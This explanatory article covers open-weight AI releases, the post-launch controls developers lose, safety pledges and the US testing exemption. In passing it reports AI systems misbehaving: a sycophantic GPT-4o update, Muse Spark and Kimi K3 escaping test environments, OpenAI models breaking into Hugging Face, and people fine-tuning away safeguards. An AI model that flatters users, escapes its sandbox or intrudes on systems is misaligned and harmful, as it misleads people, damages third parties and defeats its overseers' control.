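# Open-weight model developers and AI deployment agreements

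## What a developer gives up when it publishes weights

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Meta, Mistral and Alibaba publish such models, while companies such as Anthropic keep theirs on servers they control and sell access. A deployment agreement is a shared promise by developers about when they make models available, to whom and with what safeguards. These agreements usually assume that a developer can still control a model after launch, for example by restricting who uses it or withdrawing it, but a developer that has published the weights mostly cannot.

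### Weights and degrees of openness

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives useful answers, and anyone with the finished file and enough hardware can run the model. OpenAI published two models in August 2025, and the larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 116.8 billion weights. Its file is about 61 gigabytes and the model runs on a single data-centre graphics chip, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025); the smaller model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. The developer of a closed model never releases the file. Users type into an app or connect their own software through a programming interface (an API), and only text passes back and forth.

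Open-weight models differ from open-source software, though people often call them "open source". Open-source software comes with its source code, so that others can rebuild it. The nearest equivalent for AI would include the training code and at least a full description of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the definition from the Open Source Initiative, a standards body, and found that none supplied the data recipe it requires. The report also describes a fully open national model, for which a Swiss public consortium released the weights, data and training code. The distinction matters less for deployment agreements than it might seem, because people need only the weights to run a model. Data and code help them study or rebuild it, but publishing the weights is enough to put it outside its developer's control.

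*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of release: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, API access, downloadable access and fully open. In staged access, a developer gives the model to a few vetted users first and adds more as evidence comes in. A developer can also gate a download by requiring people to register, accept a licence or wait for approval before they receive the file. But anyone who has the file can give it to people who would never have met those conditions. The main loss of control therefore comes in moving from API access to any kind of download, gated or not.

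Someone who can download a model may still lack the hardware to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took at least eight high-end chips costing about $200,000, before servers and electricity. Mistral Large 4, published in October 2026, has a trillion weights, so at one byte per weight the file is about a terabyte. Most people who want a model of that size rent machines or use an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own hardware and sells access. These hardware requirements keep some people from using the largest models, at least for a time. But engineers can shrink models by storing each weight less precisely, or by training a small model to imitate a large one. Small imitations of DeepSeek's reasoning model already ran on personal computers in early 2025.

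### Who publishes weights in late 2026

Chinese companies are the most popular publishers of open weights. Hugging Face, which hosts weights for download, carries more than three million public models, and Chinese models took most of the top places in its autumn survey, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news account. Alibaba's Qwen team has the widest following among programmers, who have built over 170,000 further models on its work. In August 2026, Mozilla reports, DeepSeek became the first open-weight developer to lead weekly requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi series, released K3 in July. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 4 September, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*.

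Outside China, Meta became known in the field for its Llama models and now has an open version of its newer Muse Spark. Mistral, a French company, presents its open models as a way for European organisations to own and control their AI. Nvidia, which sells most of the field's chips, publishes the Nemotron models and plans to release the first of a fourth generation in early 2027, according to Mint's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 4 as Jensen Huang returns as CEO*. OpenAI and Google keep their best models closed, but OpenAI publishes gpt-oss and Google publishes Gemma. Public and nonprofit groups such as the Swiss consortium are a smaller part of the field but are more thoroughly open.

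### The powers that end with a download

A closed developer runs the servers that receive every request to its model and send every answer, so it has several chances to intervene. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes what happens to those chances once the weights are public.

A developer that publishes weights gives up control over filtering. A closed developer can run a second program that reads each request and draft answer and blocks those that look harmful. An open-weight developer can publish the same filter with its model, and Casper and colleagues think this can be very valuable, but it protects users only if the business running the model keeps it, which a careless or hostile one may not. OpenAI warned gpt-oss users that in some settings they would have to add their own safeguards to match the protections built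 into OpenAI's own products.

A company that sells access to a model through accounts can check who its customers are, look for patterns that suggest fraud or hacking, and block the customers responsible. It cannot do this with published weights, because people can run a downloaded model without an account. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that the developer cannot trace a particular misuse back to its source, so it may not learn that anything has gone wrong. The developer also cannot ensure that AI-generated material is labelled. A company can watermark every image its servers produce, but someone who runs the weights at home can skip that step or retrain the model until the mark disappears.

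A developer that publishes weights also gives up its limits on access. A closed developer can keep a waiting list, cap the number of requests or reserve a risky feature for vetted laboratories. The price of generating text in bulk can also deter malicious users, as Solaiman and colleagues note. Someone running the model independently is limited only by their hardware. Staged access also ends, because everyone who can download the weights gets full access on the same day.

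A developer can still patch a model after publishing its weights, but less effectively. When a closed developer fixes a fault, it replaces the model on its servers, and users get the new version without doing anything. An open-weight developer can publish corrected weights, but these reach only people who choose to install them, and those who want the model for harmful purposes have the least reason to do so. Tse and colleagues add that many products rely on a small number of base models, so an unrepaired flaw in one model can appear in every product built on it.

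The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that there is no way to roll back all existing copies of published weights. A developer can take down its own page and persuade hosts to do the same, which makes the model harder to find. Casper and colleagues accept that this can reduce access considerably, but it does not affect the copies people already have.

Finally, the developer loses control over tampering, which means changing the weights after release, for instance by further training, so that safeguards weaken or abilities grow. Casper and colleagues report thousands of text models that people have altered specifically to disable safeguards. Some closed developers also face this risk, because they sell further training as a service and researchers have used such services to undo safeguards. But those developers can inspect what customers submit and shut the service down.

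A developer that publishes weights keeps limited control. If it also sells access to the model from its own servers, it has its usual powers over that service, though users it turns away can go to another provider or run the model themselves. It can also put conditions in its licence. OpenAI chose Apache 2.0, which its *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes as flexible, and attached a usage policy, while Zhipu wrote its own licence for GLM-5.3. The developer can sue a company that breaks the licence, but only if it finds out about the breach, which requires the monitoring it has given up.

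### Two OpenAI releases

In 2025, OpenAI released a faulty closed model and an open-weight model within four months of each other.

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began sending ChatGPT users an update to GPT-4o, and it finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated evaluations and a small user trial had looked good before launch, and that managers went ahead although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear from early use. That night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, which removed much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the faulty model was gone about four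 days after it had reached everyone.

To make that repair, the company used powers from the list above. It watched how people used the model, patched it and then withdrew it. None of those powers would have been available in the same form for gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI had planned to release that model in July 2025 but postponed it for more safety tests. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post that Gizmodo reported. His colleague Aidan Clark wrote that "This one can't be deprecated", meaning retired from service, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). The weights came out on 5 August. By the time Casper and colleagues compared the two cases, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If a comparable fault had come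 to light, OpenAI could have published a better version and asked everyone to switch. Even the quick Sunday-night fix would have failed, because whoever runs an open-weight model writes its system prompt.

The comparison concerns what a developer can do after release. Casper and colleagues do not suggest that gpt-oss-120b turned out to need a recall. Still, the GPT-4o episode shows that testing can fail even at a company with a large testing operation, and that the ability to act after release can limit the damage. A developer that publishes weights has to rely on testing before release to prevent harm that it could otherwise limit afterwards. OpenAI seems to have reached the same conclusion. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, it trained a copy towards dangerous biological and hacking skills to see how far an attacker might get.

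Permanence is also why many users choose open weights. A business that has built a product on a downloaded model knows that the model will behave the same way tomorrow. ChatGPT's users had no such assurance in April 2025, when OpenAI released the flattering version and then withdrew it.

### Why release runs only one way

A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot withdraw them afterward. Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional" and regard this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem. Each download is a complete copy that works without any connection to the developer, so deleting the original does not affect people who already have one. People also build on what they download. To recall Qwen, Alibaba would have to reach everyone who holds the original files, the makers of its 170,000 derivatives, and everyone who has downloaded those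 derivatives.

Waiting therefore has value, because a developer that keeps a model closed for another month can still publish it afterwards, having learned something in the meantime. Mistral offered Large 4 as a hosted preview early in October 2026, trained it for three more weeks while customers sent in their reactions, and then published the weights on 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Mistral reports that, in its own tests, the share of malicious hacking requests the model refused rose from about 95 to 97 per cent between the two versions. Mistral could also have withheld the weights if the preview had gone badly.

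However, a preview of this kind only shows how people use a model while its safeguards are in place and its developer may be watching. The users who matter most for safety may be those who wait for the weights and then remove the safeguards. The developer may never see what they do, and if it does, it will be too late to reverse the decision to publish.

### What deployment agreements take for granted

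A typical deployment agreement relies on the powers of a closed developer. Signatories might promise to start with vetted users, to hold back a feature until its safeguards work, to watch for misuse and warn each other, or to suspend a model that proves more dangerous than expected. A developer can at least begin the first two before it publishes the weights, but the others require it to control the model after people have started using it. When Tse and colleagues adapted an existing risk-management framework to open weights, they found that many of its protocols likewise assumed the developer could restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. Their judgement has some credibility because Zhipu, which publishes weights itself, co-wrote the document with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

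Agreements have good reason to rely on these powers, because nobody knows in advance everything a new model can do. A developer that can correct mistakes after release may reasonably agree to launch under some uncertainty, while one that can't needs to be more cautious beforehand. Tse and colleagues therefore want open-weight developers to set lower warning thresholds than closed developers, so that dangerous abilities trigger action at a lower level. In practice, agreements with open-weight developers rely more on pre-release conditions, which are the tests, safeguards or approvals that a developer must complete before it publishes.

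People disagree about how demanding those conditions should be. The *International AI Safety Report* describes broad agreement that the right measure is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. By that measure, even an irreversible release may be harmless if equally capable weights are already in circulation. Closed developers also have limited control. Users trick closed models into giving forbidden answers too, and even a company that runs every request on its own servers sees little of what its customers do with the results.

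## Which promises in safety pledges survive a weight release

AI companies have signed three broad safety pledges with governments: the White House voluntary commitments of July 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the White House accord of 29 September 2026. Developers that publish weights have signed all three, although none of the texts has separate rules for them. Most of the clauses make sense for these developers because they concern work done before launch. The difficulties come from a few clauses about what happens after launch, and from a Seoul clause about when a company should not launch.

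### The pledges and their signatories

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. Companies promised to red-team new models, which means having testers try to make them misbehave, and to work towards sharing information about risks. They also promised to protect unreleased weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, and publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. The last two commitments concern research on harms to society and the use of AI against problems such as cancer and climate change. The law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) names the seven companies that signed in July, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reports that eight more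 joined that September.

At Seoul, sixteen organisations reaffirmed that list and made more demanding promises. Each agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists the sixteen. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

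Signatories of the one-page 2026 accord promise internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor to check them again, and a board committee to receive the reports. Most of the wording appears in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. Six executives, all from American companies, signed alongside President Trump. Others, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

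| Pledge | Signatories known for open-weight language models | Other signatories |
|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 (first seven) | Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Amazon, Anthropic, Inflection AI |
| Seoul, May 2024 (first sixteen) | Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu | Amazon, Anthropic, Inflection AI, Samsung Electronics |
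| White House, September 2026 | Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic |

The middle column includes any company with a well-known open-weight model, such as Microsoft's Phi or IBM's Granite, even if the company keeps its best models closed. When OpenAI joined the first two pledges, for example, its last open-weight language model was GPT-2, from 2019. Mistral and Zhipu depend on open weights far more than Google or OpenAI does, so their signatures are better evidence of whether an open-weight developer can accept such terms. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot appear on none of these lists, though Chinese developers have made separate domestic pledges.

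### Models outside the pledges

An open-weight developer may have signed a pledge that doesn't apply to the model it is about to publish. Where the 2023 commitments mention particular models, they cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The Seoul text covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced ones. Hugging Face's autumn survey put open models two to five months behind closed ones, so a typical open-weight model meets neither test when it is released.

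The 2023 wording can be read in two ways. It gives GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few other models of the time as examples of the frontier. If those examples set a fixed threshold, the wording covers almost every serious release since then. But the word "current" suggests that the threshold moves, in which case a company that always publishes slightly behind the leaders has very few obligations. A moving threshold is a poor guide to risk, since a model can trail the leaders overall and still be unusually good at, say, hacking. The clauses therefore matter most for open-weight models at or very near the frontier.

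### What a weight release does to each clause

| Promise | Where it appears | What happens once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team the model, with outside experts | 2023, Seoul | Survives: the developer can finish before it publishes |
| Assess severe risks and set thresholds | Seoul | Survives |
| Publish a safety framework | Seoul | Survives |
| Report on the model's abilities and limits | 2023, Seoul | Survives |
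| Do not deploy a model whose risks exceed the thresholds | Seoul | Survives, but the developer cannot reverse a wrong decision |
| Have a team, an auditor and a board committee check the controls | 2026 | Changes: they can check only controls that the developer still operates |
| Protect unreleased weights | 2023, Seoul | Changes: the duty ends for each model when the developer publishes it |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2023, Seoul | Changes: more people can look for flaws, but users choose whether to install a repair |
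| Share information about dangerous abilities and evaded safeguards | 2023, Seoul | Changes: the developer depends on others to tell it |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 2023, Seoul | Fails as a reliable signal |
| Monitor models during deployment | 2026 | Fails outside the developer's own service |
| Resolve problems promptly | 2026 | Fails for copies that people already have |
| Staged access; withdrawal of a model | None of the three by name | Fails |

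A promise to red-team survives a weight release, but it can require different tests. The 2023 text covers biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, and a model's capacity to copy itself, and any developer can test for these before launch. However, the text allows companies to test "models or systems". A closed developer can test the system its customers will use, with the filters on. An open-weight developer that tests its model only behind filters would satisfy the clause but learn little about the main risk, which is that a hostile user will run the model without them.

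The clause on weight security allows a company to publish its own models, because it covers only "proprietary and unreleased model weights". Companies promise to limit access to staff who need it, watch for insider threats and store the weights securely. These measures are meant to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release", which does not include a release the company chooses to make. Meta signed three days after publishing Llama 2, and the clause did not require it to act differently. The promise is still useful to an open-weight developer, because a leak during testing would make the weights public before the company had decided whether to publish them.

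A weight release affects the promise to share information more than the table shows. The 2023 commitment covers information about dangerous abilities and attempts to get around safeguards, which a closed developer can look for in its own records. An open-weight developer has such records only for its own service and otherwise depends on researchers, hosts or customers to report what they see. Neither text sets a deadline for sharing this information or specifies which incidents count.

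The promise to mark AI-generated material applies to audio and images, so a developer of text models has no obligation under it. A developer of open image models can meet the requirement to develop a mechanism by including a marking tool in its release and publishing a matching detector. But the clause is meant to help ordinary people recognise AI-generated material, and because users can leave the mark out, people cannot assume an image is genuine when the detector finds no mark.

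The accord is harder for open-weight developers to keep than the two earlier pledges, because it covers deployment as well as training. Meta and Nvidia have promised that, while people are using their models, the companies will monitor what the models can do and ensure that they do not hack into other systems. Each company can do this for a model it runs as a service, but not for one that people download and run themselves.

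The last row of the table is perhaps the most surprising. No signatory of these three pledges promised staged access or withdrawal, the powers people mention first when they worry about open weights. Those powers still matter indirectly, because under the Seoul text each company agrees to explain which safeguards will keep risks below its thresholds. A closed developer can cite vetted access, monitoring and the option of suspending the model. An open-weight developer breaks no promise by giving up staged access and withdrawal, but it has fewer ways to show that a capable model is safe enough to launch.

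### The Seoul promise not to deploy

Under the fourth Seoul clause, companies will set out processes to develop and deploy a model further "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". "In the extreme", they will not develop or deploy it if no safeguards can keep the risks below those thresholds. The text doesn't mention open-weight models or define deployment, but publishing weights surely counts as deployment. A developer that claimed otherwise would be excluding its most consequential decision from its promise.

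The Seoul promise can forbid a company from releasing a model's weights while allowing it to offer the same model as a hosted service. For example, a company might set its threshold at substantial help to a novice in making a pathogen, and its new model might give that help unless filters and account checks prevent it. The company can sell access to the model from its own servers with those safeguards in place. Whether it may also publish the weights depends on the first Seoul clause, under which risk assessments should consider the context of deployment, how well the safeguards work, and "foreseeable use and misuse". Thousands of altered models are already in circulation, so the company can easily foresee that someone will strip the safeguards from this one. An honest assessment then puts the published model above the threshold, and the company must keep the weights closed.

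However, the company makes every judgment behind that conclusion. It chooses the threshold, with advice from its home government "as appropriate". It may define the threshold by a model's abilities or by an estimate of risk, and the second option lets it count only marginal risk. It also decides whether its safeguards are good enough. The company must explain how outsiders take part in these assessments, "if at all", so it can comply by saying that they don't. It may also change its approach if it publishes its reasons.

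The Seoul clause still has some force. Each company has to explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations, and the text adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Someone outside the company can therefore compare a release with the published framework and object if the two do not fit. But the clause only commits developers to follow their own rules, so the weight releases it rules out depend on how strict those rules are, and a loose framework may rule out almost none.

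### A dangerous ability found a month after launch

Suppose two developers of frontier models have each signed all three pledges. One keeps its model closed and the other has published the weights. A month after launch, outside researchers show that either model, given some simple tools, can break into a common type of hospital network without human help. Both companies had missed this ability in their tests, and it exceeds the threshold in both of their safety frameworks.

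Both should share the finding with other developers and with governments, although the 2023 text commits them only to "work toward" such sharing. The Seoul text allows them to keep details from the public if disclosure would increase the risk, as long as they inform trusted bodies such as their home governments. The closed developer can use the time before the news spreads to repair its service. Secrecy helps the open-weight developer less, because it cannot repair the copies, but everyone who holds the weights would learn from an announcement what they can do with them. The 2023 text does not explicitly require either company to revise its public report, since that promise concerns new releases.

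The Seoul pledge also requires both developers to reassess the model and follow the process they wrote for a crossed threshold. The closed developer can block hacking requests, limit the feature to vetted security firms or suspend the model, and then assess the risk again. It also has more reason to guard its weights, because theft could make a repairable problem permanent. The open-weight developer can take the same steps on its own service. It can also delete its download page, ask hosts to do the same, publish a corrected version and hold back the successor. It has then arguably kept its promise, because it is no longer deploying a model above the threshold, but anyone who downloaded the model in its first month can still use it to attack hospitals.

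The accord calls for controls to ensure that "any issues are promptly identified and resolved", in a passage quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), and the board committee must see that the company has fixed what its auditors found. If the model is closed, an auditor can test the repaired service and confirm that the attack no longer works. With open weights, the auditor can confirm that the corrected version is safer, but not that people have stopped using the old one. On a literal reading, the open-weight developer has then broken its promise, and could have avoided this only by finding the problem before release or keeping the weights closed. The wording also allows a milder reading, in which the accord covers only faults in what a company itself operates and the developer has complied.

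For now, little depends on which reading is right. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord creates no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. The accord also doesn't settle who picks the auditors or what standards they will apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break public promises. If so, a signatory that publishes weights has good reason to settle the meaning of that passage before a regulator does.

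### The US testing scheme and its omission of open weights

A weight release affects the promise of outside testing before launch less than most other promises, and open-weight developers depend on this testing most. But in August 2026 the US government left open-weight models out of its voluntary tests.

The scheme began with an executive order of 2 June, which called for companies to voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government review. Anthropic had warned in April that its Mythos model was good at finding weaknesses in software. By early August officials had finished a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. On 4 August they discussed it privately with staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. Officials told developers that open-weight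 models would not go through the tests, according to The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*, citing two people familiar with the discussions.

Reports differ on which models the exemption covers. Anonymous sources cited in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* said it covered Chinese rivals' models, while Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that it covered American companies' models. In Politico, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) described the exempt models as lower-cost open ones in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The exemption probably covers both countries' models, but the government had not published the framework and, Hess reported, had no plans to. On 9 September, advocacy organisations asked the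 president to release it, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

Because the framework is unpublished, the reasons for the exemption must partly be inferred. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that a regulatory regime would "strangle" innovation and be out of date within 48 hours. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exemption in part to a lobbying campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. He says they were responding to officials who had suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, as retaliation for the alleged copying of American ones. He agrees with the campaigners that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but thinks they won more than their argument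 justified.

MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a security test in 2026, the closed version 1.1 got onto the internet because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta was then planning to publish the weights of version 1.2. He sees no sense in testing version 1.1 and exempting version 1.2, since deciding to publish a model's weights does not make it behave better. He also notes that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 escaped its test environment, according to security researchers, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

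Some people argue that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards within minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, by further training or by using a model's answers to train another. But a closed developer can notice such attempts and cut off the customer. A better reply is that a test of hacking ability doesn't have to rely on safeguards. Government testers could switch them off, or train the model to hack, and measure what an attacker would get. Because safeguards are easy to remove, there is reason to test this way before the weights are released.

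The practical case for the exemption is stronger. A voluntary American scheme has little influence over developers in Beijing or Hangzhou. And if open models trail closed ones by a few months, tests of the leading closed models already give officials some warning of which abilities will soon be available to download. But officials can't tell from those tests which open model will have a given ability, or when, and the developer gets no findings about its own model to act on before publishing it.

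Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. Five Democratic senators wrote to Trump on the day of the meeting to ask for legislation that would make testing permanent for the most advanced American models. They warned against "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on those models while Chinese alternatives look cheaper and more predictable. MacCarthy would require any model sold in the United States to pass the same safety review. He would enforce this requirement through cloud companies and hosts such as Hugging Face, because American law can reach them even when the developer is abroad. He thinks the exemption gives away something American negotiators could have offered China in exchange for cooperation.

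## The view that wide release is itself a safety measure

People often defend open weights by arguing that the benefits outweigh the loss of control. Some go further and argue that publishing capable models makes everyone safer, because no single company or government can then decide who has them. If they are right, an agreement that discourages developers from publishing weights could make the world more dangerous.

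The fullest statement of this view is Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay that Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, published on 10 August 2026. In July, 25 companies and groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Mistral, had made a shorter case in an open letter. They asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to help smaller developers get computing power and data. The release of Kimi K3 prompted the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which carries the full text. OpenAI and Google joined over the first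 weekend, and Amazon and SpaceX also signed, but Anthropic did not. Signatories did not have to publish any weights.

Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu, makes a similar case from China. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no practical way to enforce a nationality rule on a shared service, so it switched both models off worldwide (The Next Web, *Anthropic won't defend open weights*). Zhipu launched its open-weight GLM-5.2 the next day. In a post reproduced in the forum thread *GLM 5.2 Is Out*, Tang wrote that advanced AI should not be a privilege "subject to revocation at any moment". A month later he told staff that real security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight rather than technological barriers, according to *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026).

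### Concentrated control as the greater danger

Zuckerberg argues that powerful AI is most dangerous when one party has far more of it than everyone else. If only one person had an AI that could break into almost any computer system, he reasons, everyone else would be less secure. If everyone had the same AI, they could use it to find and repair the weaknesses in their own systems. He applies similar reasoning to keeping AI under human control. Because people's values conflict, he thinks no single system could be benevolent to everyone, so he would rather have many systems with different goals that check one another. In his view, the worst case is a few companies training powerful models and keeping them for themselves, even in the name of safety.

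The June shutdown illustrates what worries people who hold this view. Because of a single government order, customers around the world lost access to two leading models. Anyone running downloaded weights on their own hardware would have kept access.

The journalist Casey Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, objects to the idea that spreading power makes it safe. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, he compares advanced AI to the dragons in a television series, where one ruling house has nearly all of them until it splits and each side keeps its own. A balance of power between people who can do each other great harm may not be stable. Zuckerberg's reply is that the balance need not be equal, because police, armies and other defenders will have more computing power than criminals. They can therefore get more out of the same models, and they will sometimes have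 better ones. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes an earlier statement in which he made much the same argument. But more computing power helps only if defenders can turn it into protection before an attack succeeds.

A second difficulty is that people can have access to a model without having its weights. Much of Zuckerberg's essay is about personal assistants that Meta would offer to billions of people, including a free version. That would spread the use of AI widely while leaving Meta in control of the service. Only published weights protect people from being cut off by a company or government, and Zuckerberg's promise about those is more limited. He says Meta would resume releasing "some" open models. On the day of the essay, it published Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a personal computer.

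Zuckerberg also warns that an AI system that learned to improve itself might become so efficient that its owner gained more usable computing power than everyone else combined. He hopes several companies will reach this point at about the same time, and wants them to reserve most of their capacity for people's own goals. Open weights would do little to solve this problem, because people using an earlier published model would have neither the improvements nor the hardware.

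### Inspection by outsiders

The letter's signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. With the weights, a researcher can run a model without its filters, study its internal workings and train it further to bring out hidden abilities, without the developer's permission. A researcher using an API can do only as much of this as the developer allows. Zuckerberg and the signatories compare open models to open-source software, which they consider more secure because many people can look for and fix faults.

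But people can find a fault in a model without being able to repair it. A programmer who finds a bug in open-source software can often point to the faulty line and propose a correction, but a model's weights have no such line, and further training may only partly remove the fault. The signatories acknowledge "real and distinct risks", including that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Dario Amodei, replying to the letter on Anthropic's behalf, rejects the claim that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and that testing should settle the matter.

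Defenders of open weights can fairly reply that discovering a flaw helps even if old copies remain in use, because the developer can fix its next model and others can avoid the same flaw. How much it helps depends on whom the flaw harms. If a model writes insecure code, its users have reason to install a fixed version, unlike someone using the model to plan an attack.

### Hugging Face's use of an open model

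In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face. It used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the attackers were two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*).

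Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events after an intrusion. Staff first tried leading models behind commercial APIs, but the analysis required submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. In hours rather than the usual days, they reconstructed the timeline, found which credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Running the model themselves also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model they can run themselves ready before an incident.

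Supporters of open weights quickly cited the incident. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised the Trump administration on AI, wrote that there was "no reason to limit American models" on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Zuckerberg cites the incident as an example of companies using open models to patch vulnerabilities, although Hugging Face says it used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack. Hugging Face was more cautious, writing that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

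The case shows that safeguards on a closed model can block a legitimate defender during an emergency, and that the defender can use an open-weight model instead. It also supports the signatories' claim that closed models are not inherently safe, since the attack came from inside a closed developer. But one incident cannot show how often defenders face this problem, or whether open models help defenders more than attackers. It also does not show that defenders need the most capable weights, because the task was to analyse a log.

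Closed developers could also solve part of the problem by relaxing safeguards for vetted defenders. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cyber defence. That helps a company that has joined before an attack, but it would not have kept the credentials on Hugging Face's own machines. An open-weight model gives defenders that help and keeps credentials on their own machines, at least if they have the hardware and staff to run one, and a small hospital may have neither.

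### Attackers with the same tools

Attackers can download any model that defenders can. The signatories answer that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and respond to them. This argument is most persuasive for hacking, where the same skill can find a weakness to exploit or to repair. Zuckerberg expects AI to eventually make most of the world's code verifiably secure, but in the meantime many owners of old or neglected systems will be slow to install repairs.

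He accepts that defenders may need a head start. He proposes that developers give the government technical staff and intermediate checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) so that engineers can secure critical systems before release. He even allows that the government might have sole access to advanced systems for a time. This is a form of staged access, although he rejects a fixed review period for every model.

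Zuckerberg's argument is harder to make for biology. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while a defence against it would take years even in the best case. Defenders with more computing power would still have to test, make and distribute a vaccine. Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because it is less profitable than hacking. He wants governments to control dangerous physical materials and approve new treatments faster, and he would change course if harmful examples began to appear. By then, developers could not recall a published model that had produced such an example.

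### Foreign developers and restrictions at home

Zuckerberg warns that delaying American models by even a month could let foreign ones move ahead. People who need an open model will use the best one they can get, so if American developers stop publishing, many users will turn to Chinese models. Hugging Face, an American company, turned to one in July. A restriction would then reduce American influence over how developers build and test open models, without making those models harder to get. Zuckerberg would rather improve American open models, partly by loosening the rules on training data, than ban foreign ones.

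Amodei also opposes a ban on open weights, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. The two men disagree more about what should happen before release. Amodei concedes that the mandatory tests he favours would be effective only if China took part.

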